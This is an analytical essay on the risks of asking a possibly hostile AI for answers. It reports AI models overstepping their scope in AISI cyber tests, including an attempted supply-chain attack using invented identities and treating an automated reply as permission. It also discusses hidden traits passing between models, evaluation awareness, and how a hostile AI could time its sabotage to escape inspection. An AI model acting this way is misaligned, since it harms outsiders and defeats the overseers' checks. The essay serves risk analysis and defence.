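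Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that a sender whose preferences differ somewhat from the receiver's will communicate only roughly, by dividing the possible facts into ranges and revealing which range contains the truth. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT teaching slides *Lecture 4*, gives a version that is easy to calculate. Suppose an adviser knows what share of a budget a project needs, and every share is equally likely. The receiver wants to provide exactly that share, but the adviser always wants a tenth of the budget more. The receiver can't believe exact reports, because the adviser would inflate them. The most the adviser can credibly convey is whether the need is above or below 30%. The receiver then provides 15% after "low" and 65% after "high". An adviser who knows that the need is exactly 30% would like 40%, which is equally far from both, so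 advisers on either side of that line have no reason to lie. If the adviser wanted an extra quarter of the budget or more, the receiver could learn nothing from any message.

When the two sides' interests are completely opposed, both do exactly as well in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own) as they would if the messages meant nothing. Messages can also be useless when the sender wants a "yes" whatever the facts are. A hostile AI that always wants people to build its design will always recommend building it, so a receiver who understands this learns nothing from the recommendation.

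In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants the buyer to choose one, but doesn't mind which. If the seller truthfully reports which is better, the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds, and both sides gain. An AI that wants one of its two designs built, and doesn't mind which, might likewise have no reason to lie about which is safer. But Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for one product could determine what the seller says.

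A sender has more influence if it can commit in advance to how it will produce evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one she convicts 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

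By her own standard, the judge has lost nothing, even though the prosecutor seems to have fooled her. She was right 70% of the time when she acquitted everyone. Now she correctly acquits 40% of defendants and correctly convicts 30%, so her accuracy is still 70%.

Good's theorem implies that even a hostile sender can't make a receiver worse off on average by talking, if the receiver has correct beliefs and knows how the sender chooses what to say. Each message is then evidence of known reliability, whatever the sender's motives. The receiver could ignore every message, and will act on one only when doing so is better on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no form of communication gives the sender a larger gain than committing in advance to a rule for choosing messages, so a cleverer style of lying would not help.

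Being free to ignore an answer protects the group less than it seems to. In the machine design example, a sound machine is worth 10 and a sabotaged one loses 100. Suppose the group knows that 30% of the AI's designs are sabotaged, so without further evidence it would build none of them. The AI then adopts a procedure that endorses every sound design and 7 in 30 of the sabotaged ones. This means 70% of all its designs are sound and endorsed, while 7% are sabotaged and endorsed. An endorsed design therefore has a one in eleven chance of being sabotaged, which is exactly the level of risk at which building breaks even. If the group builds every endorsed design, its average payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 0.07 × 100 = 0, the same as if it had never asked. But it now builds a sabotaged machine 7% of the time instead of never.

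The group also has no margin for error. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, under fairly general conditions, the sender's best policy leaves the receiver indifferent between acting and not acting whenever doubt remains. If the AI actually endorses 9 of every 30 sabotaged designs rather than 7, the group's average payoff falls to −2. If the loss from sabotage is 1,000 rather than 100, the average payoff falls to −63.

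### Trusting the wrong design

Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as being about decision-makers who understand how their information was generated and respond to it rationally. People who question a much stronger mind mostly lack that understanding. Suppose a working design gains the group 10 and a sabotaged one loses it 100. The group believes that 5% of the AI's designs are sabotaged, but the true figure is 30%. It builds a design because it expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, when its true expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. If the group had never asked, it would have had no design to build and would have lost nothing.

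The group could have ignored the design at any time, but that freedom helps only someone who suspects that something is wrong. Good's theorem guarantees only that the group will *expect* to do no worse by looking, because it compares looking and not looking using the group's own probabilities. To someone who knew the true figure, keeping the design away from the group would be worth 23.

When the worst case is this bad, too much suspicion does less harm than too much trust. If the group puts the risk at 30% when it is really 5%, it refuses a design worth 4.5 on average, about a fifth of what the trusting group loses. But a group that refuses every design will never get the useful answer it wanted.

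A group could reasonably arrive at 5% by inspecting 100 earlier designs and finding five bad ones. But if the AI can predict which designs the group will inspect, it can save its sabotage for the others. Deciding to build a design without inspecting it then raises the chance that it is sabotaged. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) includes this kind of dependence among the known ways Good's theorem can fail. The theorem requires that the chance of each state of the world not depend on which act a person chooses.

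To have correct beliefs, a person also has to think of the possibilities first. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion, an economist new to AI safety suggested using the judge and prosecutor model to study persuasive AI. A commenter objected that defining the set of possible world states would be practically impossible in most cases. The judge has to consider only two states, guilty and innocent. But someone reading an advanced machine design might assign a sensible probability to every fault she can name and still miss the one that matters, if it relies on physics she doesn't know.

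### Answers that change the reader

The mindworm is fanciful, but an argument that persuades for reasons unrelated to its truth can do something similar. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument requires people to be certain that they will update correctly. He argues that people have good reasons to be uncertain about this, and that someone who is uncertain can be rationally required to refuse relevant information even when it is free.

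The machine design example shows how much risk of manipulation makes an answer not worth reading. Suppose the true chance of sabotage is 30%, the group knows this, and the AI offers to explain its design. If the readers keep their judgement, they will learn for certain whether the design is sound, which makes the explanation worth 7. But there is a probability q that it will talk them into building the machine whether or not the design is sound, which is worth −23. They should read it only if (1 − q) × 7 is more than 23q, so q must be below about 23%. Most explanations would be much less informative. If a clear-headed reading were worth only 1, the group should refuse once q exceeded about 4%. Experiments on AI persuasion are relevant to estimating q, but readers' confidence that they are hard to fool is poor evidence, because people the AI had manipulated would also think good reasons had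 convinced them.

Having the answer can still harm a reader who resists all persuasion. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that other people's responses to information can leave everyone worse off. In a standard example, homeowners can all buy fire insurance while nobody knows whose house will burn down this year. If everyone learned this in advance, insurers would refuse the unlucky owners and the rest would not need cover, so nobody would insure against fire.

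A dangerous design can cause harm even if the person who asked for it never uses it. A laboratory that receives a recipe for a new pathogen can decide not to make it, but someone might steal the disk it is stored on, and the people who read it may remember it. A rival that learns the laboratory has the recipe might develop its own, or attack first. Good's theorem covers one person deciding alone, so it doesn't account for other people, who can use the recipe even if the laboratory ignores it.

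### Declining free evidence on principle

Some people can reasonably decline free evidence because they weigh risks or probabilities differently from Good's ideal agent, even if their beliefs are right and nobody manipulates them. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) argues that looking for more evidence is not always the rational way to pursue one's goals, because the evidence might be misleading and the gains from accurate evidence may not make up for that risk.

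Buchak's theory of risk allows people to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A simple version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a cautious group uses this rule and thinks a design is equally likely to be sound or sabotaged. Building a sound design is worth +10, building a sabotaged one is worth −100, and leaving the design alone is worth 0. A free test would pass every sound design and 4% of sabotaged ones. If the design passed, the chance that it was sound would be 25 in 26, and the group would build, because it would value building at (25/26)² × 110 − 100, or about +1.7. But before the test, the group faces a 2% chance of −100, a 48% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of +10. It values that at −100 + 0.98² × 100 + 0.5² × 10, or about −1.5, which is worse than leaving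 the design alone. It therefore refuses the free test, even though the ordinary expected value of taking it is +3.

Anyone attracted to Good's theorem may see this as a reason to reject Buchak's theory, since the group is refusing the test to stop itself from later making a choice that will seem sensible at the time. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* instead argues that if this sort of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

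Good's result can fail for people who can't settle on a single probability and instead hold a range of them. *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 2008 paper by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, showed this, according to *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Good's result can also fail for some unusual probability assignments over infinitely many cases, such as one that treats every whole number as equally likely. The infinite cases matter little to a research group, but ranges of probability are common when nobody knows how an AI works.

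When a person's uncertainty is expressed as a range of probabilities, new information can widen that range. Grünwald and Halpern discuss this effect, called dilation, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. Suppose the group is confident that the chance of sabotage is exactly 5%. The AI then makes one of two equally likely remarks, and the group has no idea how they relate to sabotage. All the sabotaged designs might come with the first remark, or all with the second, or any mixture. So whichever remark the group hears, the chance of sabotage is now anywhere from 0 to 10%. If the group judges designs by the worst figure in its range, it will refuse to build, since 10% is above the limit of 9%. If the AI had said nothing, the group would have built the design, for an expected gain of 4.5. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that in some such situations people are better off ignoring the information.

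Good's theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which tells people to choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Skyrms illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected you to take that box and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. If she offered a look inside first, someone following evidential decision theory would refuse, because after looking they would take both sums whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty. An AI that predicts its readers well could put them in a similar position.

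### What precautions can change

Most of these failures are matters of degree, and a group can reduce them without having correct beliefs about the AI. Suppose the group that believes the chance of sabotage is 5%, when it is really 30%, builds only designs that pass a test. If the test accepts every sound design and catches 80% of sabotaged ones, the group's real expectation rises from −23 to 7 − 6 = +1. The group needs a test that catches at least 77% to break even. Building a small prototype first could also help. If the group would lose 10 instead of 100 from a sabotaged prototype, the real expectation of building it is +4, although this achieves little if the sabotage takes effect only at full size. A stricter threshold takes fewer resources than a test or a prototype. A group that builds only when its estimate of sabotage is below 1% would still break even if the true figure were nine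 times as high.

Consulting a second AI may also help. Wolitzky describes a receiver who hears from two informed senders and, whenever they disagree, does something both dislike, so neither sender gains by lying alone. But two AIs that told the same lie would escape the penalty, and Wolitzky notes that an action both senders dislike may not exist.

The group can limit persuasion by separating the people who read the AI's explanation from those who decide whether to build, and by agreeing in advance which findings would justify building. If that lowered the chance of being persuaded from 30% to 10%, reading the explanation would produce a gain of 4 instead of a loss of 2. A rule made in advance also protects the cautious group and the group with a range of probabilities, since either can safely look at evidence it has committed not to act on. The rule works only if people follow it even when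 the AI gives them a seemingly excellent reason to make an exception.

The danger of merely having an answer is harder to reduce by degrees. Limiting the number of readers and copies makes a leak less likely, but one leak of a pathogen recipe may be enough to cause serious harm, and deleting the file does not make its readers forget the recipe. The group has the most control over this danger before it asks, when it can still choose a question whose answer would do little harm no matter who had it.

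## How an answer can do harm, and how often

The research group has to know how answers do harm before it can choose a question whose answer would do little. An answer can persuade its readers to do something they would otherwise refuse. It can describe a drug or a program that does what the group asked for but also does something else. Even a true and honestly meant answer can put a destructive capability within someone's reach. The system may also act on the outside world while it works on the question.

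The evidence on these four routes is uneven. Researchers have tested persuasion on thousands of people and hidden content on small language models. The evidence on dangerous knowledge is mostly historical, and the best evidence on systems that act comes from a real incident in July 2026.

### Persuading the reader

Armstrong considered persuasion an oracle's most dangerous tool. He cited a role-play in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and argued by text with people who would get $10 if they kept him in. Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five games.

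Five games are weak evidence, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence from four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

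| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers who had raised money for that charity professionally increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

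The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up. Someone reading a long technical explanation from an AI more capable than she is would likewise face more claims than she could check.

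She may have better defences than the participants, who had little to lose by changing their minds. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, which suggests that a group should let some time pass between reading an argument and acting on it. In the machine design example, the group had reason to refuse an explanation if the chance of being talked into building the machine was above about 23%. These experiments don't measure that chance, because moving an opinion on a survey is much easier than getting a laboratory to build a machine. But they undermine one reason for thinking it tiny, which is that readers who can resist skilled human advocates have already faced the most persuasive arguments they will meet.

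### Room for choice

A persuasive answer can do harm by influencing the reader's judgement. A drug or a program can do harm even if the AI says nothing persuasive about it, because many different answers would satisfy the same request and the AI could give a harmful one.

Suppose the group asks for a drug and can test candidates for everything except effects that take ten years to appear. A million molecules would pass every test, but ten of them cause a fatal illness a decade later. An AI that picks blindly among the million will choose one of the ten once in 100,000 times, while a hostile AI will choose one every time. An AI with a 1% chance of being hostile therefore carries about a 1% risk of choosing a fatal drug, a thousand times the risk from an AI that picks blindly. The hostile AI can do this because all million molecules are correct answers by the group's own standard. The freedom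 to pick among answers that would all pass as correct is the AI's *room for choice*.

Having fewer acceptable answers reduces the risk more than having better tests. A new test that catches nine of the ten harmful molecules cuts the risk to a tenth if the choice is blind, but a hostile AI will pick the one it misses. If one passing answer in 100,000 is harmful on average, a request that a million answers satisfy almost certainly admits a harmful one, while a request that only 1,000 answers satisfy has about a 1% chance of doing so. A yes-or-no question leaves the least room for harm, since the AI can do harm only by giving the wrong answer or by giving the right one at a moment that suits it. Armstrong made the same point about secret messages. He thought that even letting an oracle state a probability to three significant figures adds risk compared with "yes", "no" or "undetermined". He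 also warned of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills".

An AI can make many choices in details that no reader would think to examine. If a program has 100 places where either of two equivalent expressions would do, it can be written in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways that all do the same job. A human reader has no reason to care which version the AI picks, but a machine that learns from the text may respond to the difference, and there is now experimental evidence of this.

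### Hidden content in ordinary text

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a second copy of the same model, the "student", on what remained. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers.

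*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a model can pick up a preference from ordinary sentences, rather than numbers, when their meaning is held fixed. A teacher model with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on the rest raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19 points and for eagles by 11. The effect was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins instead, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. Filtering for meaning can't stop this, because the signal lies in the choice between sentences that mean the same thing.

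Harmful aims may be more complicated than a liking for dolphins, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether more complicated behaviour can also pass from teacher to student this way. They used a chess game that the model can win only by cheating. They made a teacher cheat in every game, had it write number sequences, and trained students on the numbers. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that the researchers had not steered towards cheating. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, which had seen neither names nor French, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's.

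The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. When they retrained the whole model, the effect disappeared. It also depended on context. One student favoured wolves 50% of the time when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, and 13% of the time without it. They saw no effect in Meta's model Llama 3.1. Yet *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a preference for tigers passing through paraphrases to a version of Llama 3.1, so the effect's absence in one set-up is weak evidence that it will be absent in another. In most of this work, teacher and student also come from the same original model, and Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass between unrelated models.

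These results matter most to the research group if it plans to train another AI on the answers it gets. People who read the text won't pick up a teacher's preferences, such as a fondness for dolphins. The experiments show that two answers can mean the same thing to every careful reader and still have different effects on a student, and that inspecting what the answers say won't reveal which answer has which effect. They don't show that a hostile AI could influence a student this way on purpose, because no teacher in them was trying to.

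### True answers that make destruction easier

An honest AI with no hidden aims can still give a catastrophic answer. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues this in *ASI existential risk* (2025), on the grounds that deep understanding can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine, materials science and computing, but also to nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. Researchers may also fail to foresee the danger. In the 2000s, scientists accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice.

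The extreme case is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. Nobody knows whether one exists. Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that one does. Nielsen's example of a group that might use one is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had over 10,000 recruits in the mid-1990s, some of them scientifically trained, and leaders who wanted to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian he cites, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, and Nielsen fears that a very capable AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

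Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies have usually dealt with dangerous technologies as they arose, through treaties, policing and controls on equipment, and that AI would help with this too. He accepts that this will work in the short term, but he worries about speed, because institutions need time to adapt and even experts can misjudge what is coming. For example, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

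The total risk from this route can exceed the chance that the AI is hostile, because each new question about a dangerous subject adds its own risk, however long the AI has behaved well. On the other hand, if other scientists would have found the same dangerous fact within a year, asking brings the danger forward by at most a year. Nielsen is concerned instead with discoveries that might otherwise have taken centuries or never happened.

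The group also has more control over this kind of danger than over hidden sabotage, because it can judge the danger fairly well from the subject of a question. A proof about prime numbers, for example, is unlikely to help a cult. But this judgment can be wrong, as the mousepox case shows.

### Systems that act

An oracle by definition acts only through its answers. Many systems that people now use on hard problems aren't oracles, because they also run programs, use tools and sometimes browse the internet.

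In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing models in a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The model invented identities to push for the code to be accepted, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

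AISI then built a simulated test of the same behaviour and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes the test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates for Astra and two older OpenAI models.

| Test | Model | Runs with the behaviour |
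|---|---|---|
| July, live internet: any unsanctioned action | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| | Five other models | 0 of 44 |
| September, simulated: completed supply-chain attack | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The system again has room for choice, but in how it gets the answer rather than in which answer it gives. Nobody had told the July models to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had thought models with alignment training wouldn't need the instruction. In September, AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets elsewhere. Astra often asked for permission, received an automated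 reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as a yes.

### Why these rates are not d

It would be a mistake to read the table and conclude that asking Astra a question carries a 29% risk of catastrophe. For a system that acts, d is roughly a product of three probabilities:

d ≈ P(misconduct) × P(nobody stops it) × P(the loss can't be undone)

The tests measure only the first, with the filters off. If one attack in 100 got past every defence and one in 1,000 of those did irreversible damage, d would be about three in a million even at Astra's rate. Both figures are illustrative, and either could be wrong by a factor of 100.

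The first probability also depends heavily on the setting. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a much larger simulation, in which Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about 0.06%, and Sol had 73. The flags covered other kinds of misconduct, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those from AISI's test, but Astra looked worse than Sol in AISI's test and better in this one.

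The other two probabilities can change quickly as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so the result measures ability, not misconduct. But a more able system is harder to stop if it misbehaves. In July the defences held, but AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

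Counting catastrophes gives only a loose upper bound on d. There were none in 122 runs, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 2.4% per run, even if the runs were just like the question the group wants to ask. The group in the fairly safe world could tolerate a risk of 0.55%, and would need about 540 runs without a catastrophe to show that d was below that. For the drug that would save a million lives, where the limit was one in 16,000, the group would need about 48,000 such runs.

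### Extrapolating from small samples

Developers have a similar problem, since they test a model on perhaps a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in testing. (The lead author is Erik Jones, not the economist Charles Jones.)

A language model can give different answers to the same query, so their method treats each query as having an *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a single answer shows the bad behaviour. A query may look safe after one answer and still have a p of one in 10,000. Most of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest p, and the highest p tends to rise as people send more queries.

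The researchers convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. A result from the statistics of extreme events suggests that, among the highest scores, ln S(ψ) is close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

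Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. On this straight line, each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a p of 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 a p of 10⁻¹. A group that ran 1,000 queries and read one answer to each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Based on the forecast, though, it should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to have a one in ten chance of a bad answer.

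Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, for dangerous chemical and biological information and for power-seeking. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. This is accurate enough to help a developer decide whether to add safeguards, but for the research group, a tenfold error could change whether the risk is worth taking.

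The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. A model that behaves differently when tested breaks this assumption, even if the queries are worded in an identical style. For example, anyone who tested the student that answered in French only on prompts with men's names would have measured a rate of 0.0%, and more such prompts would have made the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. If a hostile AI attacks only when it recognises a real and important question, that recognition triggers the attack, just as a woman's name triggered the French. The ten highest scores in the test then contain no trace of the behaviour, so the line fitted to them can't predict it.

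Current models do notice when they are being tested. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside findings about the model's awareness of evaluation. This awareness can distort results in either direction. AISI believes that Astra may have attacked in some runs partly because it recognised a simulation, in which case the 29.2% overstates what it would do elsewhere.

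Armstrong proposed a way around this problem. The group asks the AI many questions that people could answer given enough time, and only after receiving the answers does it choose at random which ones to check. The AI can't tell which answers people will check, because nobody has decided yet when it responds. If a thousand checks found no bad answers, the group could be 95% confident that the rate of bad answers was below about 0.3%. This bound applies only to questions that people could answer themselves, so it doesn't cover the harder question the group wants to ask.

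### Are harder questions more dangerous?

FAWS assumed in 2012 that the danger, d, was roughly the same for every question. If d is higher for harder questions, the questions most worth asking are also the riskiest.

There is some direct evidence that hard problems make models more likely to overstep their limits. In part of the July runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" and more transgressive solutions. The September attacks also happened during difficult challenges. Hard problems also take longer, which gives a system more opportunities to go wrong. The median run in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened network took 15.4 hours.

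Hard questions also tend to need a more capable AI, and their answers are harder for people to check, so more harmful answers will pass as correct. Nielsen's argument likewise suggests that harder questions are more dangerous, since the deepest truths bring the most power to do harm.

AISI concluded that difficulty does not fully explain the model's unsanctioned actions, because in some of the July runs it took them despite having all the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had also reported a week earlier that it found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so misbehaviour was not confined to one unusual challenge.

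The difficulty of a question is also a poor measure of how much choice an AI has in answering it. It may be extraordinarily hard to settle whether an old conjecture is true, but the answer is a single word. Tidying up a hospital's software is routine by comparison, yet the request has an enormous number of acceptable answers, some of which could do serious damage. A hostile AI can therefore do harm by answering an easy question, provided somebody uses the answer.

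Two kinds of difficulty matter here, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one. The pressure to break rules depends on how hard the problem is for the AI, while the chance that harm goes unnoticed depends on how hard the answer is for people to check. A drug design might be easy for the AI to produce but impossible for the group to assess, so the AI would have little reason to cheat but a lot of freedom in choosing which design to give. A long calculation might be hard for the AI but easy to check, so the AI would be more likely to cheat but also more likely to be caught.

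A request for something that doesn't exist is the worst on both counts. Its u is zero, and unless the AI is allowed to report that there is no solution, it can satisfy the group only by deceiving it or breaking the rules.

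## A useful answer must exist and must be constructive

Even when the thing requested exists, it may never reach the research group in a form it can use. The earlier examples mostly set u, the chance of a useful answer, at a round 10%. A group that wants a better figure can estimate u in parts:

u = P(an answer exists) × P(the AI finds it and gives it) × P(it is constructive) × P(people can check it)

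Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The *existence requirement* is that an answer must exist, and the *constructiveness requirement* is that the answer must supply the thing itself.

| Condition | Probability, if the earlier conditions hold | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| An answer exists | 0.5 | 50% |
| The AI finds it and gives it | 0.6 | 30% |
| It is constructive | 0.5 | 15% |
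| People can check it | 0.4 | 6% |

The chance of meeting all four conditions is only 6%, even though none of these illustrative figures looks hopeless alone. That lowers the largest tolerable d from 0.55% to 0.33% in the fairly safe world, and from 44% to 32% in the desperate one. The table also assumes that acting on a checked answer makes things better. A group that doubts this should include a fifth probability in the product.

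A more capable AI mostly raises the second figure. Even an AI that found and gave every answer would raise u only to 10%, while checks that worked 80% of the time would raise it to 12%. A group with limited money may therefore gain more from better tests than from a stronger model. The conditions also affect one another. A stronger model may give answers that are harder to check, and a particular drug is easier to test than a claim that some unspecified drug would work.

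The first figure depends on how the group words its request. There may be no single drug that cures every cancer, but a drug that slows one particular cancer very likely exists. The group might also ask for an answer in an impossible form, such as a one-page proof of a theorem whose shortest proof fills a book. In mathematics, even "prove this or refute it" may have no answer. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory if those axioms are consistent.

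### Learning from failure

Suppose the group asks and gets nothing. If p is the initial probability that an answer exists, and each try finds an existing answer with probability q, then after n failures

P(exists) = p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

With p at 50% and q at 20%, as in the earlier example of a group that never gives up, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if an answer exists, and 100% if none does. After five failures, the chance that an answer exists is therefore 0.33/1.33, or about 25%, and the chance that the next try succeeds has fallen from 10% to about 5%.

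Nobody knows q for an unsolved problem, so the group has to estimate it from similar problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI models on 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and formal verification of every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or about 3%, and the other models solved none. Three of the problems that no model solved have since been solved by other means, so 63 remain open. If q is 3%, five failures lower the chance that an answer exists only from 50% to 46%. A stronger model or a larger budget could make q much higher, and each failure would then be stronger evidence that no answer exists.

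The label "open" is also a poor guide to whether anyone has an answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Erdős's problems, and experts then evaluated the results. The experts classified 13 as addressed, but for eight of those the project had found a solution already in the literature. The other five solutions seemed to be new. Thirteen out of 700 is not a success rate, because it mixes finding old solutions with producing new ones, and because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The eight rediscoveries point to a fairly safe use for a capable AI, since an AI that can answer only by naming a published human proof has little room for choice.

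Repeated failures are weaker evidence that no answer exists if they share a cause. For example, an AI that lacks an idea the solution needs may fail on every try. The table shows how the chance that an answer exists changes from a starting point of 50%.

| Assumption about the tries | After 1 failure | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 20% chance of finding an existing answer | 44% | 25% | 10% |
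| Each has an independent 3% chance | 49% | 46% | 42% |
| There is a 20% chance that the AI can find an existing answer at all; if it can, it does so at once | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| The AI withholds every answer it finds | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is why "no answer found" is weak evidence from an AI that may be hostile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an answer exists, and an honest AI would find an existing answer 80% of the time. If an honest AI reports failure, the chance that an answer exists falls to 17%. But if there is a 30% chance that the AI is hostile and would report failure whatever it had found, the same report lowers the chance that an answer exists only to 31%. It also raises the chance that the AI is hostile from 30% to 42%, because a hostile AI is more likely to report failure than an honest one.

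A "yes" requires less trust than a "no", because the AI can prove it with an example. If someone asks whether a delivery van can visit 20 towns and return home in under 1,000 kilometres, a map of one such route proves that it can, no matter who drew it. Proving that no such route exists means ruling out about 60 million billion possible routes, by argument or by brute force. Some negative answers have short proofs, such as the nineteenth-century proof that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass. But most computer scientists doubt that every "no" to a question like the one about the van has a short proof.

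A conversation can sometimes prove a "no" that a single message can't. Suppose an AI claims that no relabelling of the points in one network would turn it into another. The tester secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels and asks the AI which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough AI can always tell. If they are the same network with different labels, the AI can only guess, and it has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row.

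### Knowing that a code exists

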